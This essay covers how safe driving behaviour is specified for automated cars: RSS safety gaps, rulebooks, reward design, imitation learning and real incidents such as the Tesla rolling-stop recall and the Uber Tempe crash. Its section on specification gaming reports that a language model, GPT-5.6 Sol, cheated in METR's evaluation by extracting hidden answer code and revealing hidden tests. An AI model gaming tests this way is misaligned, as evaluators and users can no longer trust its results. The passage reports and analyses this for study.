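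In an illustrative case, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the lead car may brake at 8 m/s². The follower's response time is 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s². The follower covers 10.4 metres before braking and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The lead car takes 25 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is about 43 metres. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum gap to about 24 metres.

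The table adds other assumptions, all for two cars at 20 m/s. The 0.3-second row uses example values from Hasuo.

| Response time | Acceleration during response | Follower's braking | Lead car's braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34 m |
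| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | No limit (stops instantly) | 68 m |

At this speed, a car following 30 metres behind another is too close under the assumptions in some rows of the table and correct under those in another. The proof that RSS prevents collisions is sound for every row, because it shows only that RSS prevents them if that row's assumptions hold.

The follower's braking rate is partly a commitment about how the car itself will brake. A developer who assumes 6 m/s² gets a shorter gap, but the car then has to brake that hard when necessary, including on a wet road with a lorry close behind.

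Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit for the lead car's braking covers more of what real cars can do but makes the follower drive more cautiously. With no limit, the follower would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. They want regulators to set these limits, with different values for human and robotic drivers and for rain, ice or snow.

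### What the car must do when the gap is too small

Under RSS, a follower whose gap has fallen below the minimum is at fault only if it fails to make what Mobileye's researchers call the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate faster than the limit. It must then brake at the required rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off from a standstill while the gap is unsafe.

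No grace period is therefore needed here when a car cuts in. The follower has to start braking, and if a collision still follows, the driver who cut in is to blame. But the guarantee against collisions covers only a proper response that begins from a safe gap, so a car that cuts in very close can still cause a crash the follower cannot prevent.

The researchers designed the rules so that a car can deal with every other vehicle separately. The car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. Small changes to the rules would make this impossible. For example, if a car also had to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind while braking for the car in front.

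RSS begins from five common-sense rules:

- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is something that others give, and a driver must not take it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Each rule needs its own formulas. When two cars approach each other in the same lane, for instance, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. The rule about limited visibility applies to a row of parked vans. To turn that rule into a speed for the car, someone has to assume how quickly a hidden pedestrian might step out.

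*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports the distance formula itself by using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that RSS avoids collisions along the direction of travel and is optimal there. The project also turns the formal model into Python code that preserves the proof, so that the model can be compared with cars in a simulator.

### IEEE 2846 and the objections to RSS

Advocates have promoted RSS in several standards bodies, most notably in the work on the IEEE 2846 standard. Its 2022 edition gives a minimum set of assumptions about how road users move that any safety model for automated driving must consider, according to Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. The standard leaves further refinement of these assumptions to regulators and manufacturers, and does not specify how they should depend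 on the operational design domain.

This is useful because a developer who has to state an assumption can't hide it in the code. But it doesn't settle whether the right gap is 43 metres or 24, and the UN rules also leave that choice to the manufacturer.

The most serious technical objection to RSS is that engineers have to write and prove its rules for one type of situation at a time, and there are a huge number of situations. It is also very hard to prove that a complex controller obeys even the existing rules, especially if it contains neural networks.

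Hasuo replies that the complex controller needs no proof if a simpler one can take over from it. In a simplex architecture, the complex controller drives most of the time and is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety. A separate module keeps checking the RSS conditions. When they are about to fail, it hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, and it can hand control back once the gap is safe again. The safety proof then needs to cover only the module and the simple controller. This seems the most practical use of RSS for a learned system, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network reaches its decisions. It offers no protection in situations that no rule covers, where safety depends on the complex controller alone.

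Hasuo also argues that a proven rule stays proven, so the collection of rules can only grow and may be useful for decades. The proofs will stay valid, but their assumptions might become outdated if future cars brake harder than today's.

RSS can also make a car too cautious. Its responses can be harsh on passengers, and a gap of 43 metres at 72 km/h is more than two seconds long, so other drivers will probably move into it. One proposed extension lets the car swerve as well as brake, so it can safely follow at a shorter distance. Hasuo suggests adjusting RSS's assumptions to the type of road and the local driving culture, and taking account of signals such as a blinking indicator.

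*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye's original paper expresses RSS in equations of motion but doesn't put the rules into a formal logic, so nobody can derive what they imply together. *Algorithmic Ethics* restates the rules as obligations and permissions, with an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and permission to drive assertively.

Most of these replies come from people who work on RSS and want it to succeed. They are reasonable, but the main limitation remains: RSS defines when a car is blameless. It guarantees a world without accidents only if every road user follows the rules and its assumptions are right, including the assumption that the car measures distances and speeds correctly. Among human drivers, a car can follow RSS perfectly and still be in collisions that a more defensive driver would have avoided. The rule about avoiding crashes where possible prevents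 some of these collisions, but how many depends on which escapes the engineers count as possible.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A car may be unable to obey all its rules at once, for example when it can avoid a collision only by crossing a solid line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, which assumes that a car sometimes has only bad options and must still choose the least bad.

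In a rulebook, each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including what all the other road users do, and returns a violation score. Zero means the car complied fully, and higher scores mean worse violations. The designer has to decide what makes a violation worse. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could return 1 for any violation, but then a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would have no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the greatest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy that the impact transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will still brake.

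The designer then ranks the rules by priority. The order can be partial, meaning that some pairs of rules are unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it scores better. If every pair of rules is ranked, the highest-priority rule on which two outcomes differ determines which is better, just as the first letter on which two words differ determines their alphabetical order.

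If two rules have no ranking between them, the rulebook may not say which of two outcomes is better. Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage. A regulator can fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers, who can refine the rulebook in three ways:

- They can add a priority between two rules that had none.
- They can merge rules of equal rank into a single score, for example a weighted sum.
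- They can add a new rule below all the others.

The paper proves that none of these operations reverses a preference already in the rulebook. A national rulebook could therefore grow into a detailed local one without losing anything the regulator decided.

### The van that blocks the lane

A van has broken down in the car's lane, beside a solid centre line, and nothing is coming the other way. The car can wait behind the van, cross the line to get past, or squeeze past without leaving its lane. This example is adapted from one by Censi and colleagues, and the numbers are illustrative.

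| Option | Missing side clearance | Time across the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 m | 0 s | Grows until the van moves |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 4 s | 5 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.6 m | 0 s | 5 s |

None of the options involves a collision. If the designer ranks the remaining rules in a seemingly sensible order, with clearance first, the solid line second and delay last, squeezing past is ruled out because it does worst on clearance. Waiting and crossing tie on clearance, but crossing breaks the solid-line rule, so the car waits. Delay would count only if the two options also tied on the solid line. The car will therefore wait for as long as the van stays there, even for five hours, and still meet its specification.

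The three refining operations can't fix this because they preserve every existing preference, and this rulebook already ranks waiting above crossing. Someone has to change the rules or their order, and every way of doing so has a drawback.

A designer can instead rank progress higher, as Censi and colleagues do in their own example, which puts "don't stay blocked" above both clearance and lane keeping. They tried two versions in a planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked next, but stayed in the lane and passed too close when lane keeping did. Both versions get the car moving, but the back of a queue at a red light also blocks the lane, so the designer has to define "blocked" in a way that excludes it. Ranking progress above clearance also means that, if there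 is no room to cross the line, the car will pass a driver who is unloading the van even if the margin is only just enough to avoid a collision.

The designer could keep the order but **let the line rule lapse after a time**, with an exception much like the one for cars that cut in, so that the car may cross once it has waited for 60 seconds. The car would then wait a minute behind every broken-down van, and somebody would have to justify another number. The exception also needs a legal basis. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022) considers a similar case, in which the car's own lane is blocked and the next one is free. It suggests that a developer might justify crossing the line under the necessity clause of Germany's law on minor offences, but that courts or ethics councils may have to decide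 afterwards whether the justification holds.

**Weighing the line against the delay.** The designer could instead give the two rules equal rank and merge them, counting each second across the line as 20 seconds of delay. Crossing is then equivalent to 85 seconds of delay in total, and the car crosses if it expects to wait longer than that. This resembles what many people would do, but it requires a forecast of when the van will move. It also gives up the protection of a strict order, because a long enough delay can outweigh any violation of the line rule. Developers train many learned systems with weighted rewards, which also lack this protection.

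A company could also have the car call a remote operator, but this takes staff time, and the operator may decide by a standard that isn't written down.

The time limit seems the best of these options for this street, because it leaves the clearance rule unchanged and anyone can read the exception and object to it. The best option could easily be different near a bend, where crossing the line is much more dangerous.

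### Who chooses the order

The order of the rules can determine which vehicle the car hits. In another of nuTonomy's tests, two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and the researchers limit its braking to 3.5 m/s², so it can't stop in time. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way, which makes the impact harder but not the car's fault.

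Censi and colleagues say that this kind of ranking fully captures the idea behind RSS. It captures the emphasis on fault but doesn't specify any of RSS's distances. It also shows that a rule about blame and a rule about harm can require opposite actions.

They conclude that engineers shouldn't make these choices. They put human safety at the top but consider every other priority among the groups of rules open to discussion. After a public debate, they want national or global regulations to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. The discussion could cover many rules. In 2019 nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited operating domain. The company estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

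Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could learn from the way local people drive how much clearance to leave, and that developers could learn some of the less critical rules and priorities in the same way. They argue that this can't compromise safety, even if someone tampers with the data, because the hand-written safety rules keep the highest priority. That depends on what those rules cover. A rule against collisions, for example, would still allow a car to learn to pass parked vehicles with 30 centimetres to spare, which is too close if someone opens a door.

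### Recording the assumptions behind a rule

A formula with a 3-second grace period contains no record of why someone chose 3 seconds or which roads they had in mind. Salem and colleagues make this objection to work that translates German traffic law directly into logic, including work by Althoff's group. ISO 21448 requires developers to be able to trace a specification back to its origins, which they can't do from a list of formulas alone. Some German legal scholars also question whether such translations are valid. Rulebooks have a similar problem, since the right order may change with the situation, and choosing an order for each situation requires further assumptions.

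Their alternative uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in a domain and the relations between them, written so that a program can draw conclusions from it. An ontology for driving includes lanes, signs, pedestrians and manoeuvres. The developers start with a source such as the traffic code and analyse it as German lawyers analyse a case, by posing a question, setting out the relevant definitions, applying them to the facts and stating the result. They enter the facts in the ontology and add rules that lead from facts to permitted manoeuvres, linking each rule to its legal source and the assumptions behind it. A program then checks that the rules don't contradict one another.

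Salem and colleagues try this on a pedestrian crossing. German law requires drivers to let pedestrians cross if they foreseeably intend to, but doesn't specify how to recognise that intention. The researchers use a chain of three rules. If the car is near a place with the right road markings and the blue sign, there is a valid crossing. If a pedestrian is near a valid crossing, they assume the pedestrian intends to cross. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car must stop.

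In the first test scenario, a pedestrian walks up to the crossing, and the rules correctly require the car to stop. In the second, the pedestrian crosses the road a little before the marked area, between the car and the crossing. The ontology divides the road into zones, and this pedestrian's zone does not count as near the crossing. Although the rules are consistent with one another, the program infers no intention to cross, so the car keeps its speed and hits the pedestrian.

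The researchers repaired the specification by removing the condition about the pedestrian's exact position. This has some support in German court decisions, which have sometimes allowed pedestrians to cross just outside the markings. The car now stops for everyone who stands on the pavement close to a crossing, including people who are only waiting for a friend, so the rule needs more conditions. The example covers only two scenarios, so it can't show whether the method would work for a whole city, and Salem and colleagues acknowledge that ontologies are hard to scale up. Because the assumptions were recorded, the faulty one was easy to find once the researchers had thought of testing a pedestrian in that position.

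## Rewards and human examples in place of a specification

Many developers of learned systems write no rulebook. Instead, they choose a training signal, such as points for progress or recordings of human drivers, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its behaviour fits that signal. The signal still ranks outcomes, as a rulebook does. It determines, for example, how many crashes a faster journey is worth, but usually nobody has written that number down, so someone has to calculate it.

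### How many crashes a reward allows

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a number called a reward after each step. Training makes it favour actions that lead to a high total reward over the whole drive. The reward is a performance measure in Russell and Norvig's sense, written as a formula that a computer can evaluate several times a second.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studies ten of them closely. Its first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car that stays parked, but the one that crashes earned a higher total under seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison. One of the seven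 was for a racing game, where a crash harms nobody.

The usual cause is that points for progress far outweigh the penalty for crashing. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point per metre and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. By one estimate, a car that crashes after 500 metres scores about 501 points, while a parked car scores zero.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash each would accept. They compared staying parked with a gamble in which the car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The two are equally good when

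G_parked = p·G_success + (1 − p)·G_crash

where G is the total reward. One of these rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing an intersection. It deducts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for reaching the other side. Assuming that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car runs out of time after 20, the totals are:

| Outcome | Time penalty | Other points | Total |
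|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stays parked | −1 | 0 | −1 |

This gives p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashed every 110 metres would score as well as one that stayed parked.

The other reward was stricter, but its limit was still about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

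Small details can change how much risk a reward allows. Isele and colleagues gave the car 60 seconds to cross instead of 20 where something blocked its view. A car that stays parked the whole time then loses 3 points. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even point between crossing and staying parked falls to fewer than two safe crossings per crash. The longer limit therefore makes crossing worthwhile at a higher risk of a crash in the places where the car can see least.

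We can also apply this reward to the row of parked vans, although nobody designed it for that street. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h for 100 metres takes an extra 4.8 seconds, which loses the car 0.24 points. A collision loses it 10 points, plus the 1 point it would have earned for arriving. The car therefore scores better by staying at 50 km/h unless slowing down would prevent a collision on at least one pass in about 46. The reward implies a prudent speed, but not many people on the street would accept it.

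A designer could raise the collision penalty. In the intersection reward, it would have to rise from 10 points to about 9 million for parking to score higher than driving whenever the car crashes more than once in 100,000 km (an illustrative target). With a penalty that large, a system that drives badly early in training might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its full value.

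Their estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and the rewards came from research projects rather than commercial fleets. But the estimates are so far from human crash rates that better assumptions would hardly close the gap.

### Hints and hand-tuned weights

Thirteen of the 19 publications also used rewards to hint at how to drive, such as a reward for keeping to the centre of the lane. Researchers call this reward shaping. It can speed up learning, but a penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

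All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the system drove. This can catch obvious mistakes, but it fits the reward weights to the simulator and training method the team used. It also leaves the team with no justification for a weight except that it worked in that setup.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses a reward that makes some of these trades harder. At each step, it multiplies six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance and comfort. If one score is zero, the car earns no driving-quality points for that step, however well it does on the others. The reward also includes separate penalties for serious events and a bonus for reaching the goal, so the size of those penalties still affects how much risk is worthwhile.

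### Copying human drivers

With imitation learning, developers don't have to choose weights. They record people driving and train a network to predict the path each person took. If the people drive well, the network should learn their judgement about speed and clearance without anyone describing it.

In its simplest form, training penalises the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, point out that distance is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a person brakes hard and stops 1 metre behind a lorry. A plan that stops 1.5 metres earlier is safe, while one that stops 1.5 metres later hits the lorry, but both have the same error. (The distances are illustrative.)

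Imitation also trains a network to repeat a violation that most drivers commit. Suppose 80 of 100 recorded drivers roll past a stop sign at 10 km/h and the other 20 stop. A network that predicts the most common behaviour will roll past at 10 km/h. One that minimises the squared error in speed will predict the average, 8 km/h, which is also illegal. These results follow from the training objective and were not measured on real cars. Developers can prevent this behaviour by removing the violations from the data, but they then need a rule for deciding which drivers to copy.

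Rare events have the opposite problem, because the recordings contain too few of them. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a paper from Waymo, searched about 10.3 million km of driving for unusual and difficult scenes. Automatic filters kept about 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers reduced that to about 0.03%. If a network's error in those scenes were 100 times its usual error, its average error over all the driving would rise by about 3%, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily miss the weakness.

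Developers can give rare scenes more weight, but each recording still shows only one response. *DriveZero* also notes that recordings contain few examples of drivers recovering from mistakes. Once a network drifts from the paths people took, it has little to copy and its errors can build up.

### The rolling stop Tesla chose

Tesla's engineers deliberately programmed the "rolling stop" violation into its software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), submitted to NHTSA, describes a function that let cars pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without first stopping completely. Tesla introduced it in October 2020 in the test version of its Full Self-Driving software.

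The function worked only if the owner had enabled it, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less. The car also had to be moving below 5.6 mph and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

Many people drive this way, and Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function. But it broke traffic law and, according to the recall report, could increase the risk of a collision. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function through a software update.

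Because engineers had written the behaviour as a separate function, the agency could discuss its exact limits with Tesla, and Tesla could switch it off. If a network had learned the same behaviour from human drivers, there might have been no list of conditions to examine and no single setting to change. Tesla would have had to retrain the network or add a rule that overrode it.

A larger recall followed a year later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, the agency told Tesla in January 2023 that it was concerned about the software in four types of road situation and asked for a recall. Fortune (2023) reported that the recall covered 362,758 vehicles and that one of the problems was failing to come to a complete stop, so disabling the rolling-stop function had apparently not eliminated incomplete stops.

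### Training on rule-based scores

Researchers now often supplement imitation with a score for each plan. Many use NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, which simulates a few seconds of a planned path and calculates

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. A zero for NC or DAC makes the whole score zero, but a high score on one of the other three can make up for a low score on another. Researchers usually report the result out of 100.

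Shang and colleagues first train a network on a mixture of this score and similarity to the human path. They then show it pairs of plans. The preferred plan scores well on both counts, while the rejected one is unsafe but close to either the human path or the preferred plan. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method from the training of language models, which minimises

loss = −log σ( β·[ log(π_w / π_w,ref) − log(π_l / π_l,ref) ] )

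Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities the network gives the preferred and rejected plans, and "ref" marks the probabilities from a fixed reference network. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two networks. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 if the networks are identical. If training doubles the preferred plan's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls to 0.22. The finished system scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, 1.9 points above the best method that used imitation alone.

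Xiaomi's engineers went further and removed human paths from the training targets. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated driver that receives exact information about the scene, then trained a camera-based network to copy that driver. The best version scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers.

The network won mainly on progress, with 92.5 to the humans' 87.5, and progress accounts for almost all the points the humans lost. Xiaomi shows scenes in which a person hesitates although the road is clear, so some of the extra progress may be a real improvement. But the humans scored 100 for avoiding collisions and the network 99.2, so the win doesn't show that the network is a safer driver. The collision comparison favours the humans, because the other vehicles in NAVSIM follow recorded paths and don't react to a new plan. Still, if we care mostly about collisions,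 we might reasonably prefer the humans' result.

Replacing the human examples did not produce the gain by itself, either. In a controlled comparison in *DriveZero*, a smaller network scored 93.92 when it learned from human paths and 93.61 when it learned from the simulated driver. It reached 94.41 only when it also learned from the simulated driver's paths to alternative destinations in the same scene, which a recording cannot show.

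Both systems train on the same score used to evaluate them, so a higher result partly shows that training fitted them to that score. On HUGSIM, a test in which each action changes what the car faces next, Xiaomi's best version scored 46.6, compared with the previous best of 38.5. Even so, a score of 46.6 suggests that strong results on short plans don't carry over easily to longer drives.

### Training on human ratings

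NAVSIM's score is also unreliable in some of the scenes that matter most. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, which has no clear outline for calculating a time to collision. The score heavily penalises a car for leaving the road, even when going partly off it is the best way to avoid an emergency.

Waymo therefore asked experts to rate three possible five-second paths in each of several hundred scenes, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). A new plan earns a "rater feedback score" based on how closely it matches the rated paths. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), the final score is the average over eleven categories of scene, so results with cyclists count as much as results at intersections, even though the data contain more intersections.

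Training on such ratings seems to help, though the gains so far are modest. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the rater score of a vision-language driving model from 7.78 to 7.91 on scenes it had not trained on, and its NAVSIM score from 88.2 to 90.7. The paper attributes much of the NAVSIM gain to less hesitant driving and warns against treating that score as a direct measure of how well a car interacts with others.

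*VL-DPO* (2026) compares preferences with imitation more directly. Imitating the path that raters liked best improved the rater score more than preference training alone did, and combining the two worked best. Comparisons generated by a vision-language model produced better results than the human ones, possibly because the model supplied up to 11 per scene and the human ratings only 3. Using model-generated comparisons makes training data cheaper, but the standard for good driving then comes from a second neural network, and somebody has to check its output too.

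### Specification gaming

In specification gaming, a system satisfies the measure it is given but defeats the measure's purpose, as when a vacuum robot dumps out dirt to collect it again. A driving reward function that rewards progress at each step may teach a car to go round in circles and never arrive. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the system is at fault for correctly maximising a flawed reward. They found no catastrophic cases of specification gaming in the driving papers, perhaps because designers who tune rewards by trial and error notice the obvious cases.

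To look for subtler cases, they suggest that an engineer take a drive with some unwanted behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculate the reward for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

Gaming can also make it hard to measure what a system can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Task length is measured by how long a person would need.

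METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that the organisation had tested with the same software set-up. The estimate therefore depended on how the evaluators counted those runs:

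| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its runs are the same in every row. Changing the definition of a correct run raises the estimate more than twentyfold.

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it suits a customer who needs the work done as requested. This method may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the same credit for finding an answer as for working it out. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its judgement that the model was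 not far ahead of others relied instead on the general trend in AI and on benchmark results from OpenAI.

Driving tests can have the same problem. Suppose a car gets through 90 of 100 stop-sign intersections without a collision but rolls through 60 of those 90. Its success rate is 90% if rolling stops count as successes and 30% if they don't, so the testers should define success before they see the results.

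### What ratings and rules can each do

Ratings are most useful when several plans are acceptable and one is clearly better. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes which acceptable plan is better as the key question in many driving situations. A rater can recognise a considerate way past a cyclist or a flock of birds without defining "considerate" or "flock", and a network may apply that judgement to similar scenes. The survey cautions that what the network learns depends on how informative the compared plans are. Even a perfect rater can't teach the car to slow down for the parked vans if every plan passes them at 50 km/h.

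A rule can cover an event that no recording contains, and it can forbid an action outright instead of only penalising it. People can also read a rule and object to it, as they did with the rolling stop. A learned reward is harder to check. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate one fully without already knowing the true objective, although a tester can at least check that it ranks a parked car above a crash.

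Developers can combine the two by ranking hand-written safety rules above learned preferences, as Censi and colleagues proposed for rulebooks. *DriveDPO* uses rule-based scores only during training, and the finished network picks the plan to which it gives the highest probability. That plan could still be unsafe, so the car would need a separate safety check, like the one in a simplex architecture.

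## Finding the situations a specification leaves out

A safety check protects a car only in the situations its rules cover, and someone has to think of those situations first, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Hazard analysis and searches of driving records help find missing situations, but neither can show that none remain. Three documented failures of driverless cars suggest that companies also leave out situations their own staff know about.

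### Why a specification stays incomplete

Words such as "reasonable" are hard to turn into requirements, so a regulator might prefer a number. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. This target is exact, but nobody can check it on a single drive. Even with no accidents, a fleet would have to run unverified cars in traffic for about 3 million hours to support the claim with 95% confidence. Engineers therefore derive separate requirements for the sensors, brakes and control software that should together achieve the target. Leahy and colleagues say that checking whether these requirements are correct and complete still needs research.

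The surroundings are a second difficulty. A verifier checks the car against a model of the world, and nobody can add a factor to that model without knowing it exists. Streets also change after the car is released, partly because of the cars themselves.

Many requirements also use categories with no exact boundary. "Pedestrian" clearly includes a person walking along the pavement, but engineers have to decide about a child on a scooter or somebody pushing a bicycle. With a learned system they usually supply labelled examples, and training sets the boundary. Philip Koopman made this point about ten years ago in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Engineers traditionally write code to meet requirements and then test it against them, but with machine learning, he said, "you don't know how to write the requirements". If everyone in the training scenes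 wears an orange safety shirt, the network may learn to recognise orange shirts. The article also describes a Google network that had learned from its examples to identify dumbbells only when an arm was attached, though no one had specified the arm.

Networks have improved a lot since then, and a hat is unlikely to confuse a modern detector. Koopman's point about requirements still applies, because a set of examples doesn't show which features the developers meant to matter.

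### Searching for gaps

ISO 21448 divides the scenarios a car may meet by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples here are illustrative:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A parked van with a clear view all around it | A new kind of delivery robot that the car happens to avoid |
| **Hazardous** | A parked van that may hide a pedestrian | A pedestrian whom another vehicle throws into the car's lane, until someone thinks of it |

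Developers reduce known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. They also search for unknown hazards, and stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Dividing hazards into known and unknown helps to organise the work, but it doesn't measure how many are still unknown.

**Hazard analysis** starts with a list of the car's functions, such as braking, changing lanes and pulling over after a collision. For each function, analysts ask what would happen if the car did it too early, too late, too strongly, not at all, or when it should not. They trace each answer to a possible injury and write a requirement to prevent it. For example, the car should not pull over when a person is under it.

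Analysts can use this method to find a danger that has never occurred, and they don't need to predict the chain of events behind it. But the results depend on their imagination and on the list of functions they start with. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that existing techniques rely on an exhaustive analysis of causes at the design stage, which is unrealistic in an environment this complex. They describe a shift towards checks made while the system runs. But in an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor that detects weakened brakes doesn't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid some roads or stop altogether, so someone still has to specify the fallback.

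In **scenario mining**, a program searches the fleet's recordings for hard braking, near misses or moments when a person took over, and engineers turn the interesting ones into tests and requirements. Waymo's search for rare scenes is an example. Mining can reveal combinations that no analyst would have imagined, and how often they occur.

The search works only on what the fleet recorded and how the software labelled it. If perception labels a pedestrian "unknown object", a search for pedestrians will miss her. A rough estimate of how much remains unseen comes from the Good–Turing method, a statistical technique that uses the events seen only once:

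chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all events seen)

Suppose engineers sort 2,000 unusual events into types, and 60 types contain a single event. About 3% of future unusual events should then be of a new type, or about three a day if the fleet records 100 unusual events daily. The estimate doesn't show whether the new types are dangerous, and it fails if the fleet moves to another city.

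### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 107 metres away and travelling at 72 km/h. Constant braking at less than 2 m/s², which most passengers would hardly notice, would have stopped the car in that distance.

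The software had a rule for predicting where each kind of object would go, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It treated an unknown object as stationary. A pedestrian near a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing, but a pedestrian elsewhere had no goal, though the software might still predict a crossing from her movement if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. The record of the last few seconds, condensed:

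| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
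| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking steadily across the road the whole time.

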